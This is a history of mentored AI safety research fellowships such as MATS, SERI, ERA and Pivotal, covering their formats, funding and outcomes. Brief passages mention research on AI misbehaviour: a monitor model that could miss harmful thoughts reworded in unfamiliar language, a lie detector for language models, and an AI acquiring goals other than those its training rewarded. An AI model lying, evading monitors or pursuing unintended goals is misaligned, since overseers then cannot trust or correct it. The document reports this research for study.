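# Mentored research fellowships in AI safety, 2021 to 2026

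## What a mentored research fellowship is and what existed before 2021

A mentored research fellowship in AI safety is a short program that pays people to do full-time research under someone established in the field. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes both technical and policy work. The fellowships take students, recent graduates and people leaving other careers. The largest program, MATS (originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars, where ML stands for machine learning), started in late 2021 and counted 631 alumni in 2026.

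### The parts of the format

Programs differ in their details, but nearly all share the same parts, including competitive entry. Applicants to MATS submit a written application and complete further assessments, and mentors then rank the people they would like to supervise. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate from the forum LessWrong that the selective full-time programs accept 3 to 10 percent of applicants.

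Fellowships last a fixed term of about three months. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* advertises one of the shorter programs. CBAI's *Apply Now* offers ten weeks, MATS runs for twelve, and LASR Labs in London runs for thirteen. Fellows receive a stipend so that they can work full time on the fellowship. MATS pays $6,400 a month and also covers housing, meals, travel and computing. CBAI pays $8,000 for the whole ten weeks.

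Each fellow has a mentor, usually someone with a full-time research job elsewhere. MATS tells fellows on its *Winter 2026* page to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, and CBAI promises one to two hours. One hour a week adds up to about twelve hours over the whole program, so much of the day-to-day support has to come from other people. Research managers, who are program staff, check in regularly and help when a project stalls. The other fellows in the cohort also help, and at MATS they share an office, meals and housing.

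A fellow's main task is a research project. The question often comes from the mentor, but the fellow does the work and is responsible for it. Most MATS fellows agree on the scope with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at a symposium at the end. Most Pivotal fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. GovAI, an organization that studies AI governance, uses the same format for policy research. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a cohort that worked from January to April under expert guidance.

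Many fellows stay longer than three months. About 75 percent of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in the program. Pivotal reports that about 70 percent of its recent fellows continued for up to six months.

### The three-stage picture

Organizers tend to describe entry into the field as a pipeline that runs from an introductory course to mentored research and then to a job or a doctorate. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a typical first stage, is a free 30-hour course in which an expert leads online discussions in groups of about eight. BlueDot lists MATS and seven other programs as next steps its alumni take, and includes AI companies' safety teams among the jobs that follow. The programs have long assumed the same order. In 2022 SERI, the Stanford group that then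 ran MATS, asked applicants to know as much about the field as an introductory course would have taught them.

In practice, the middle stage has steps of its own. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes the fellowships as "upskilling", and its author thinks that someone who applies to MATS with no other experience has little chance of getting in. The author recommends doing BlueDot, ARENA (a bootcamp of four to five weeks in engineering skills) and SPAR (another mentored research program) first. People can also get stuck in the middle stage, going from one program to the next without reaching a job, which the overview calls "fellowship hopping".

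One commenter on *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* argued that most AI safety researchers do their first research with a professor at their own university, on some other subject, and then usually take a research master's or a doctorate. The commenter said that diagrams that leave out universities and show only AI safety organizations add to an impression among undergraduates that they will probably have to drop out. The commenter gave no count, but the point is fair, and it means fellowships matter most to people who have no professor to work with, or none who knows the field.

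Someone who has finished an introductory course still needs practice at research and a person to tell them when their work is going wrong. SERI's organizers believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory research, and that reading alone served many people worse. They offered no data for this. They also thought that ordinary obstacles held back many capable people: no contacts among possible mentors, no peers to talk to, too little money, and a low tolerance for risk. A fellowship addresses these obstacles fairly directly by providing a mentor, a cohort and a stipend. Its fixed term helps with the risk, since a person can try research for a summer without giving up much else.

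The other need is evidence that an employer will believe. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers rely most on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Generic academic references count for little, because professors tend to praise all their students. Employers want references they trust because they have few senior people to supervise juniors, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm.

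MATS runs a program that produces such references, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it describes the report as a synthesis of impressions. But the organizations interviewed also complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials solely to identify people worth hiring, which raises the question of whether fellowships train researchers or screen them.

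### How it differs from the other routes

A reading course gives participants knowledge and contact with peers, but little practice at research. For example, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course is for people still choosing a direction, and they finish it with a digital certificate and a view of which path fits their skills.

A company internship is closer to a mentored fellowship, because the intern works beside a team of researchers. However, Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* admits only enrolled students, which excludes software engineers who want to change fields, and its projects don't have to be about safety. Such a post also doesn't necessarily lead to a job. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026* advertisement is for students who will not be looking for full-time work afterwards, and the company rules out making the post permanent.

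A doctorate can provide everything the middle stage is meant to provide, but it takes years instead of a few months. It may well cost less per month. Live Forever Club's *DPhil Scholarships available at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2019) reports an offer of university fees and at least £19,000 a year for living expenses. MATS now spends $19,200 on a stipend and $24,000 on computing for each fellow over twelve weeks, not counting housing and food. The fellowship's advantage is that it is faster, so people who find that research does not suit them lose less time.

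A grant for independent study pays for the recipient's time. The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 grant report includes $60,000 for one person to study independently and carry out a few "special projects". The recipient already had strong references, which a newcomer lacks.

| Route and example | Length | Money | Supervision | What the person leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course (BlueDot Impact) | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | Free | A facilitator for a group of about eight | A certificate and an overview of the field |
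| Mentored fellowship (MATS) | 12 weeks, often with 6 to 12 months more | $6,400 a month to the fellow, plus living costs and computing | A mentor for an hour a week or more, and a research manager | A finished project and a mentor who can vouch for the fellow |
| Company internship (Google DeepMind) | 12 to 24 weeks | The company bears the cost | A host team in the same office | Research experience inside a company |
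| Doctorate (Live Forever Club, on the Oxford scholarships) | Usually three to six years | Fees and at least £19,000 a year | An academic supervisor throughout | A degree, a thesis and usually publications |
| Independent study (Long-Term Future Fund) | Varies with the grant | $60,000 in one case | None built in | Whatever the person manages to produce |

### What a newcomer could do before 2021

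One option was to apply for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which is now replacing it with a new fund. The average grant, including those to organizations, is a little over $42,000. The fund was willing to support people for their promise, even without a clear project. In its *August 2019* report, a grantmaker recommends one recipient while "not yet clear on what projects he will pursue", citing medals in mathematics competitions and a record of volunteering. The grant may have been a good decision, but the recipient still had to find research questions, critics and colleagues on his own.

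AI Safety Camp was founded to help people find research colleagues. Linda Linsefors, who wanted other researchers to work with, looked for them at a conference in London in November 2017 and left with a rough plan for a retreat. The first camp took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and lasted ten days. It received 32 applications and accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. The participants chose their own topics, formed five teams and prepared online for about six weeks before the camp. The volunteer organizers spent €11,572, or roughly €550 per participant. For the second camp, held in Prague from 4 to 14 October 2018, they lengthened the preparation to seven weeks and did not charge participants. AI Safety Camp still runs today.

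The camp lacked mentors. The original proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, included a more experienced adviser for every team, but many senior researchers were slow to answer emails and the teams had to find their own advisers. The organizers had expected a shortage of experts, so they designed the camp to use little of the experts' time by having participants help one another. With this design, no senior researcher watches a participant work for long enough to give a reference. Even so, within a month of the first camp, one team had funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many of the rest were already junior researchers or had settled their career plans before they came.

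In the summer of 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford, ran a Summer Research Fellowship that was much closer to the later format. It grew out of a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran for six weeks in 2018 and for eight weeks, with 11 fellows, in 2019. FHI received about 300 applications and took 27 fellows for six weeks of remote work, according to *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. The fellows received stipends, and 23 gave final presentations. Eighteen volunteer mentors supervised 24 of the fellows, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes a week. The organizers found mentors more easily than they had expected, and at least ten more people would probably have agreed to mentor if a fellow had been working on the right topic.

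Fellows rated mentoring the most valuable of 19 components, at 1.73 on a scale from −1 to 2, while the final presentations scored 1.00. They also credited each of the six weeks with about the same share of the benefit, between 14 and 17 percent, so a longer program might have continued to help them. Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, who ran the fellowship, thought six weeks was a little short for a research project. But they expected most of the value to come from contacts, skills and changed career plans, for which six weeks seemed enough. They warned that they had made no special effort to draw out criticism, so the ratings are probably too favorable. Mentors changed their view of how promising nine of the fellows were, which suggests that the fellowship was also useful for screening.

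FHI's fellowship offered little to someone who wanted to do technical safety research. Only three of the 27 projects were technical, while 13 concerned AI governance. The fellowship was also short, and it did not last. FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship* page announced that it would not take applications in 2021. FHI also had a salaried program, which its *Research Scholars Programme* page places somewhere between a research degree, a residency and a fellowship. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* in London also dates from 2020 and has run every year since.

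On the technical side, the closest thing to a modern fellowship was an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) names nine interns. Each could take their own project from first idea to publication, with a doctoral student as mentor. Of these nine, Beth Barnes went on to a job at DeepMind and Chris Cundy to a doctorate at Stanford. CHAI (2018) reports that its interns also had a weekend workshop with interns from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another Berkeley organization, including Linsefors and Evan Hubinger, who by 2022 was mentoring at MATS.

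CHAI asked applicants for a background in mathematics and computer science but did not require research experience (CHAI, 2020). The internship's basic form has changed little since. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* describes 12 to 16 weeks with a mentor, paid at $5,000 a month for in-person interns, with most projects leading to a workshop paper on which the intern is first author.

An intern had to fit the interests of one research group, and the mentor was often a doctoral student, whose recommendation probably carried less weight with employers than a senior researcher's. There were also very few places. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists eight people, all mentored remotely. CHAI (2021) reports sixteen interns and collaborators the following year, its largest intake until then.

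## Summer programs on existential risk at Stanford and Cambridge, 2020 to 2022

FHI did not run its summer fellowship in 2021, and a group of students from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) took over much of the fellowship's role. Faculty and students had launched SERI on 15 May 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. SERI's fellows could work on any such risk, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Students at Cambridge and in Switzerland soon ran similar programs.

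### SERI's summer fellowship

SERI's student organizers came largely from Stanford's effective altruism group, part of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), the student who took over the group in mid-2019 recalls that it then had effectively one organizer and poorly attended weekly discussions. Two years later, the same circle was running much of SERI, including an online conference with over 1,000 attendees. The author credits the faculty directors and a large funder, but otherwise describes the organizers as "mostly an unorganized team of students who care a lot".

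These students cared about careers at least as much as about research papers. The author measured the effective altruism group's success by how many members planned their careers around doing the most good, and thought a university was perhaps the best place to find talented people who had not yet settled on a career. A paid summer of research fits that aim well because it gives students a reason to spend ten weeks on a subject they might otherwise only read about.

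In 2020 only Stanford students could apply. SERI opened the program to applicants worldwide in 2021 and ran it online for ten weeks, as it announced in *Summer Research Internship* (2021). FHI staff helped to run it. About 70 people took part, and the organizers thought SERI provided a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk that year. They attributed this partly to FHI's absence, but it also shows how few of these internships existed.

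Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In March 2021 it recommended $210,000 for stipends, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university groups. That is $3,000 for each of the 70 participants, so either the stipends were small or other money helped pay them. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* lists another $400,000 in June 2022, for a cohort less than half the size.

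Applicants in 2021 proposed their own projects. SERI told them that a proposal needed "a credible path" to reducing a catastrophic risk, even if only slightly, and warned that somebody had probably researched their topic already. SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* describes a model of a bird flu outbreak, a study of balanced diets for a world with little sunlight, work on nuclear risk in South Asia, and a project on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers goals from observed behavior. The subjects were too varied for one supervisor to judge, so each fellow had a mentor from the relevant field, who gave advice while the fellow did most of the work alone.

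### One fellow's summer: Lennart Heim on compute

Lennart Heim's four-part series *Transformative AI and Compute*, published from September 2021, came out of that summer's fellowship. Heim had a background in electrical engineering and had worked on running machine learning on small devices. He spent about 300 hours on the project, which he called a "research trial" of his interest in the topic and his fit for it. His mentors both worked outside Stanford: Ashwin Acharya at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and Michael Andregg at the hardware company Fathom Radiant.

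The project was about how much computing, or "compute", developers use to train AI systems, and what this means for forecasting and policy. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Transformative AI and Compute* repeats the analysis with a dataset of 57 systems, 28 of them newer than OpenAI's. Heim found almost the same doubling time, 3.6 months, for the years OpenAI had covered, but 6.2 months for the whole period from 2012 to mid-2021. Compute grows about twelvefold a year if it doubles every 3.4 months, and about fourfold if it doubles every 6.2 months. Only three of the newer systems had used more compute than the largest one on OpenAI's list. Heim warned that most of the figures were estimates and that the rule for including a system was loose.

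Heim then argued that governments could regulate compute more easily than other inputs to AI, because it takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and depends on a few suppliers. He went on to make a career of compute governance. 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* introduces him as a researcher on the subject at GovAI, and he is a corresponding author of the paper on computing power and AI governance by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and others (2024).

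It would be hard to find a better outcome for a summer fellowship, so this one is probably not typical. Heim also already had the engineering knowledge the project needed and was helping to organize the Swiss program. The fellowship seems to have given him time and direction. He credits Andregg's thoughts on AI hardware with making him reconsider what he wanted to research.

### Cambridge and Switzerland

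Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021, and the Stanford organizers say SERI inspired it. CERI ran its first summer fellowship that year. The 2022 round was much better funded. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program* lists a grant of $509,543, or about $21,000 per fellow if CERI spent all of it on that summer's program.

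The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) offered a third version. By 2022 the programs looked like this:

| | SERI | CERI | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Applications | About 325 | About 650 | About 80 |
| Fellows | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Stipend | $7,500 | £5,600, plus housing and food | CHF 6,000 |
| Setting | 12 in person, 21 remote | Together in Cambridge | Mostly remote, with at least a week together |

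CERI was the most selective, accepting fewer than 4 percent of applicants, compared with about 10 percent at SERI and 26 percent at CHERI. Even so, Shiralkar reports in *Announcing ERA* (2022) that more than 60 percent of CERI's 2022 fellows were undergraduates.

*CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) lists 19 projects from that summer. Six were about AI, four about biological risks, four about nuclear risks, two about extreme climate change and three about other subjects. Aldred explains that CERI valued the fellows' future careers more than the research they finished in one summer.

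Some of the research was still useful. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied the risk that someone could order synthetic DNA and use it to recreate a virus such as smallpox. Companies that make DNA can screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but benchtop DNA synthesis machines and simpler ways to assemble short pieces make misuse harder to prevent. Pálya and Delaney compared list-based screening with machine learning methods that predict what a sequence does, and examined whether companies could follow the existing guidance in practice. They produced a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review, according to *CERI Fellows 2022* from CSER, the Cambridge research center where one of their mentors worked.

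### What fellows and organizers reported

In 2022 the three programs put the same questions to their fellows at the start, middle and end of the summer. Fellows generally rated their enjoyment 8 or 9 out of 10, and all but two were happy with the pay. They rated their gain in research skill at 5.7, on a scale where 5 meant the gain from an academic internship of the same length. Networking and learning to do research were among the parts of the program they most often chose as most valuable.

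The before-and-after answers are less encouraging. At the start, fellows put their chance of working on existential risk for at least five years at about 80 percent on average, and this figure did not rise. Their average comfort with taking on a large research project did not rise either, because most gained a little confidence but a few lost a lot. Fellows may have learned how hard research is, which would be useful, or they may not have learned much. Mentors could have helped settle this, but the survey covered only fellows. Of the 50 fellows who answered the last round, the organizers could match only 25 to their first answers.

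The figure for career plans probably stayed flat largely because of whom the programs admitted. Someone who is already 80 percent sure cannot become much surer. CHERI took some applicants who knew little about the field, hoping for a larger counterfactual effect, and its fellows did change more, including four who became considerably less likely to pursue such a career. At the University of Chicago, where about two thirds of that summer's fellows were new to the subject, an organizer saw a dramatic rise in how important the fellows thought it was. A program that picks the most committed applicants gets fellows who stay in the field, but it can take less credit for their staying.

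Fellows who were at least partly in person left with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favor, compared with four for fully remote fellows. A week or two together in person seemed to bring most of this benefit. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes a 2022 Cambridge fellow whose favorite part was "by far the other fellows", though the program chose which comments to publish.

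Nearly everyone found their mentor friendly, but ratings of mentors' usefulness formed one high cluster and one low one. The survey's author thought an oddly worded scale might partly explain this. Most CERI fellows credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, while nearly all SERI fellows credited themselves with less than half. SERI had stopped asking for a project proposal by then, so fellows were already moving from choosing their own questions to working on ones that others helped to shape.

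Applicants had complaints too. CERI's form included essays that took about two hours, so if all 650 applicants took that long, they spent 1,300 hours applying for 24 places. One commenter on Shiralkar's announcement asked for a shorter first round and for feedback to people who narrowly missed out. Shiralkar replied that the long form helped applicants explore the field, and that several had said they learned from it. Moritz von Knebel, a 2022 fellow, agreed and said he would have found the effort worthwhile even if CERI had rejected him, though he admitted he might be biased.

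### From every risk to AI

In December 2022 Shiralkar moved the fellowship from CERI to a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). CERI went back to being a student group. The new name was partly meant to reduce confusion over acronyms, and it left the organizers free to run the program outside Cambridge.

ERA's first summer program, in 2023, still covered a broad range of topics. Its 34 events over eight weeks included talks on nuclear negotiations, solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight away from Earth to cool it) and AI alignment. By the end of that summer, the Cambridge program had supported over 60 people since 2021, according to *Insights of an ERA* (2023). Fellows gave it 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they gained but 7.1 for research skills. The organizers thought their attempt to teach research methods had mostly failed, partly because a theoretical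 project on AI and a study of treaties require different skills.

ERA narrowed its focus to AI soon afterwards. In 2022 its mission was to "reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe". In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2025*, it was to "reduce the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI". *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* lists three tracks, all on AI safety or governance.

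CHERI took a similar path. *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* (2024) reports that CHERI was renamed Pivotal, moved its fellowship to London and limited it to AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. The organizers said they moved because few people in Switzerland worked on such risks. They had found that a seasonal fellowship is a poor way to build a new research community, because fellows leave when it ends. Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* shows that Pivotal was advertising research on frontier AI by its seventh cohort, in early 2026.

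Money is probably part of the explanation. ERA relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose support totaled about $1.75 million by December 2023, according to another wiki entry, *Existential Risk Alliance*. The grant of January 2023, described in Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*, was for research on existential risks in general. The next one, described in Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*, was for a fellowship on "risks from advanced AI". The wording doesn't show whether the funder or the program shifted its focus first. But programs covering several risks could get AI money too. The Chicago fellowship still had that broader scope when it won a grant through a call for work on transformative AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*.

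Fellows' own priorities also supported a focus on AI. In the 2022 survey, they clearly ranked AI as the greatest existential risk both before and after the summer, while climate change fell in their rankings. A program on one subject is also easier to run well, because staff can teach methods that most fellows will use and fellows can criticize one another's work in detail. That matters more when each mentor has only about an hour a week.

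Biosecurity continued, increasingly in programs of its own. Plan Canada's *ERA:AI Fellowship Summer 2026* mentions a separate ERA fellowship on AI and biosecurity, and Pivotal has launched one on defenses against biological threats. Neither ERA nor Pivotal has a replacement program for nuclear war or climate change.

SERI's original summer fellowship went back to serving Stanford students. In 2026 it still offered ten weeks with a mentor on any existential risk, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, whereas the early MATS program, which SERI also ran, specialized in AI alignment.

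## How MATS began, 2021 to 2022

In the fall of 2021, SERI started MATS alongside its summer fellowship. The new program focused on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. MATS began with a six-week trial under one mentor, and a year later it had seventeen mentors.

### The trial under Evan Hubinger

SERI wanted more people to work on alignment theory, by which it meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the only mentor. The organizers asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge reading course that grew into BlueDot Impact, to recommend promising students. They then interviewed those students.

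SERI paid participants for ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each then chose an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, from a set Hubinger had picked. Their final task was to write a "distillation and expansion", a post that explained the research more clearly and added something to it. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 of these posts between 7 and 17 December 2021, and Hubinger used them to decide who would go on to do new research.

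This was a sensible test for a program with one mentor. Hubinger had picked the source posts, so he had a good idea of what an account of each should contain. The participants had only recently finished an introductory course, and 60 hours is enough to understand a difficult argument but rarely enough to find and answer a new research question. The participants' posts were also public, and SERI asked readers to vote and comment on them. It also invited other researchers Hubinger knew to take on a participant whose post they liked.

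A good distillation shows that its author can follow a technical argument, notice missing steps and write clearly. The expansion gives some idea of whether they can add anything. Neither is much evidence of whether they can choose a good question or keep working for weeks without an answer. A year later, Nate Soares of MIRI and Vivek Hebbar set a similar exercise for MATS applicants. They said it was largely for finding good distillers, though it also gave them "some signal" about researchers.

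In the next stage, participants spent two months working on problems from a list that Hubinger supplied. Ryan Kidd, who took part, recalls on the podcast Into AI Safety that there were five participants and that it was all "pretty informal". If each planned post had one author, Hubinger passed between a third and a half of the people in the trial.

### Growth by streams

Kidd was doing a doctorate in physics in Australia and had run a university effective altruism group. He visited Berkeley during the program and gave the organizers many suggestions, and they invited him to help run the next round. The founders soon left. Oliver Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Victor Warlop stayed for one more cohort. Christian Smith joined, and he and Kidd have led MATS since.

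Kidd chose the summer 2022 mentors from among researchers whose writing had influenced him and people who spent time at the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley. He later thought this was a "very arbitrary" way to influence the future of the field, and began to consult a group of experts. In April 2022 SERI named six mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports seven mentors and 31 fellows. The announcement for the following winter named 17 mentors.

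MATS could grow this quickly because it was divided into streams. A stream is one mentor, or a small team of mentors, with its own research topic and fellows. Each mentor wrote the questions for applicants and set the first research directions. The organizers provided what all the fellows needed, such as housing, offices and seminars. They did not have to be experts in every topic, and the mentors did not have to agree with one another. A new mentor therefore added places for several fellows without adding much work for existing mentors.

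SERI also chose this structure because it considered alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not settled on a shared approach, and it wanted to support many approaches that were unlikely to all fail for the same reason. It called MATS "mentor-centered", and mentors could leave whenever they wanted and decided which fellows would get funding after the program ended. This made the program attractive to busy researchers, but also made a fellow's experience depend heavily on one mentor.

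The summer program filtered fellows again after admission. They read part-time for four weeks, then spent two weeks on a "research sprint" with their mentor to see whether the two suited each other. Only those who did well went to Berkeley for the eight weeks of full-time research. SERI believed mentors' time was the main limit on the program, and said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Distillation was still one way to use the sprint, and one fellow posted a distillation of another piece of Hubinger's work three days after the sprint was due to end.

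### The mentors' questions

SERI asked each mentor to provide application questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. Anyone who applied to three mentors had to answer three sets of questions. *My SERI MATS Application*, which a successful applicant posted in 2022, shows what this involved.

Gray's questions were about language models. Applicants had to choose a risk that future models might pose, explain how to demonstrate it in a model as weak as GPT-2, design a benchmark to measure progress on it, and say how they would spend $10,000 on useful data. The applicant imagined one model checking descriptions of another model's thoughts for signs of harm, and worried that the checker would miss a harmful thought in unfamiliar wording. The proposed benchmark would measure how many ways a model could paraphrase a sentence.

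Gao's questions were about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows and not just what a human observer would believe. For one question, applicants had to explain why penalizing models for resembling a simulation of a human does not work. Another set started with several classifiers that could tell huskies from lions. Applicants had to define a new classifier that used different features from all the others, then write a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, to produce it.

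An introductory course would not have prepared many people for that last problem. But the applicant wrote the answers quickly in one pass, later crossed out parts that no longer seemed right, and still got in. At least in this case, the mentors seem to have cared more about how the applicant thought than about polished or correct answers.

Some of the questions for winter 2022 were harder. Soares and Hebbar described theirs as essentially research questions, and MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. For one question, applicants had to suppose they had an infinitely powerful computer, design an AI that would maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, and list every difficulty they noticed, including why any of their ideas failed. The distillation exercise in the same set could require up to 100 pages of reading.

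These questions probably saved mentors time, because people with little interest in a topic were unlikely to finish them. But applicants did hours of unpaid work for a place they might not get. SERI did warn them that one strong application could be worth more than several moderate ones.

### What the first cohorts cost

Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first cohort. It lists $1,008,127 for the second, which it first funded in April 2022. For the third, it recommended $2,047,268 to BERI and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, another nonprofit.

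| | First cohort, 2021–22 | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Fellows | 5 | 31 | 58 |
| Fellows per mentor | 5 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Main grants | $195,000 | $1,008,127 | $3,585,268 |
| Grants per fellow | $39,000 | About $32,500 | About $61,800 |

The number of fellows per mentor fell, so MATS grew by adding mentors and not by giving each one more people to supervise.

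The costs per fellow are rough estimates. The first is too high if the grants also paid for the trial, because the trial had more than five participants. Divided among 10 to 15 people, $195,000 is $13,000 to $19,500 each.

The summer 2022 figure may be too low because it is unclear who paid the stipends. SERI offered each fellow $6,000 for the training and sprint and another $16,000 for finishing the program. If Open Philanthropy's grants covered both, only about $10,500 per fellow was left for housing, offices, travel and staff. That seems very little for eight weeks in Berkeley, so at least some of the stipend money probably came from elsewhere. The full cost could therefore have been as high as $54,500 per fellow.

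For the winter cohort, the Long-Term Future Fund offered stipends of the same size. Adding $22,000 to the grants brings the total to about $84,000 per fellow. MATS also introduced a research support team that winter, which would explain some of the increase but probably not most of it.

Open Philanthropy separately funded the London extension for fellows who continued after Berkeley. In October 2022 it recommended $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company in London, for office space and operations. It later added $245,000 for the third cohort's extension.

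MATS never took money from the Future Fund, the foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Kidd. This was fortunate, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few days after the winter cohort was due to begin its training. But SERI had suggested the Future Fund to fellows as a possible source of money after the program, so some may have lost that option.

### From theory to experiments

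Theory stopped being the main focus as soon as the program grew. Gray's questions about benchmarks and data already had little to do with reasoning from first principles. The winter mentors included Neel Nanda, who studies the computations inside trained neural networks; Owain Evans, who runs experiments on language models; and Hendrycks, who builds benchmarks. Several theorists were also mentors that winter, including Wentworth, Soares and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy.

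The change is clearer in what fellows produced. MATS's page on the winter 2022–23 cohort, *Winter 2023*, lists eight papers. Six report experiments on language models, and a seventh studies a neural network that solves mazes. The eighth, on how to reward honest predictions when a prediction can affect the outcome, is mainly mathematical. The list probably exaggerates the change, since alignment theorists often publish their work as forum posts rather than papers.

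In one of the papers, fellows Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini worked with their mentor Alex Turner and others on steering a language model without retraining it. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Adding that difference to the model's activity as it generated text made the text more positive. Three other fellows worked with Evans and others on a lie detector. They asked a language model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, then used a simple statistical model to judge from the answers whether it had lied. The detector also worked on types of language model and types of lie it had not been trained on.

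SERI's wish to support many approaches explains why MATS chose these mentors better than the release of ChatGPT does. Most of the new mentors had research agendas of their own, and SERI had announced them by October 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Experiments on language models also suit a two-month project, because they can give a beginner results within days. The funder may have had some influence too. Kidd says that in the early days there was much more discussion with Open Philanthropy about what research it wanted to support, though he denies that MATS simply chooses mentors to please funders.

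Some people questioned the new direction. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that it made little strategic sense to keep working out by hand how neural networks function. Its author favored automated methods and "black-box" methods, which do not look inside the network. After a reader commented, the author added that manual work could still help test particular scientific theories.

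### Leaving Stanford and changing names

MATS separated from Stanford gradually. SERI had provided the first organizers and the name, but outside nonprofits had handled the grants from the start. By fall 2022, SERI was telling applicants that it could not provide funding itself. It described MATS as a joint initiative with BERI, supported by Conjecture and Lightcone Infrastructure.

The program kept the name SERI MATS into 2023. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* uses it, Open Philanthropy described its grant for that cohort as support for SERI's program, and the organizers were advertising jobs at "SERI MATS" in June. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, which set deadlines in November, calls the program "MATS (previously SERI MATS)", so the program publicly changed its name between June and November. MATS now describes itself as independent and lists Kidd and Smith as co-founders, although Kidd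 started as a participant and Smith joined after the trial.

MATS has kept its initials but changed its full name twice. "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which MATS uses on its newsletter page. The ampersand made room for alignment work that was not theory. Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* gives the current name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security", and Kidd uses that name when listing his post as chief executive, which he has held since 2026.

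## PIBBSS and the recruitment of researchers from other fields, 2022 to 2026

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021, and it ran its first summer fellowship in 2022. They wanted people who had spent years studying fields other than AI alignment, whereas SERI expected MATS applicants to have studied alignment already. The fellowship pairs alignment researchers with scholars of brains, evolution, physics, economics and other subjects, most of whom have done research at graduate level.

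### What other fields could offer

In 2021 the AI systems that alignment researchers worried about most did not exist yet, so nobody could study them directly. Ammann and TJ thought researchers could still learn about them from things that already behave in complex or intelligent ways, such as animals, brains and markets.

Some alignment researchers were already doing this. Evan Hubinger and his coauthors had compared training an AI system to biological evolution. Evolution favored humans who left descendants, but humans ended up wanting many other things. An AI system could likewise end up with goals other than the ones its training rewarded.

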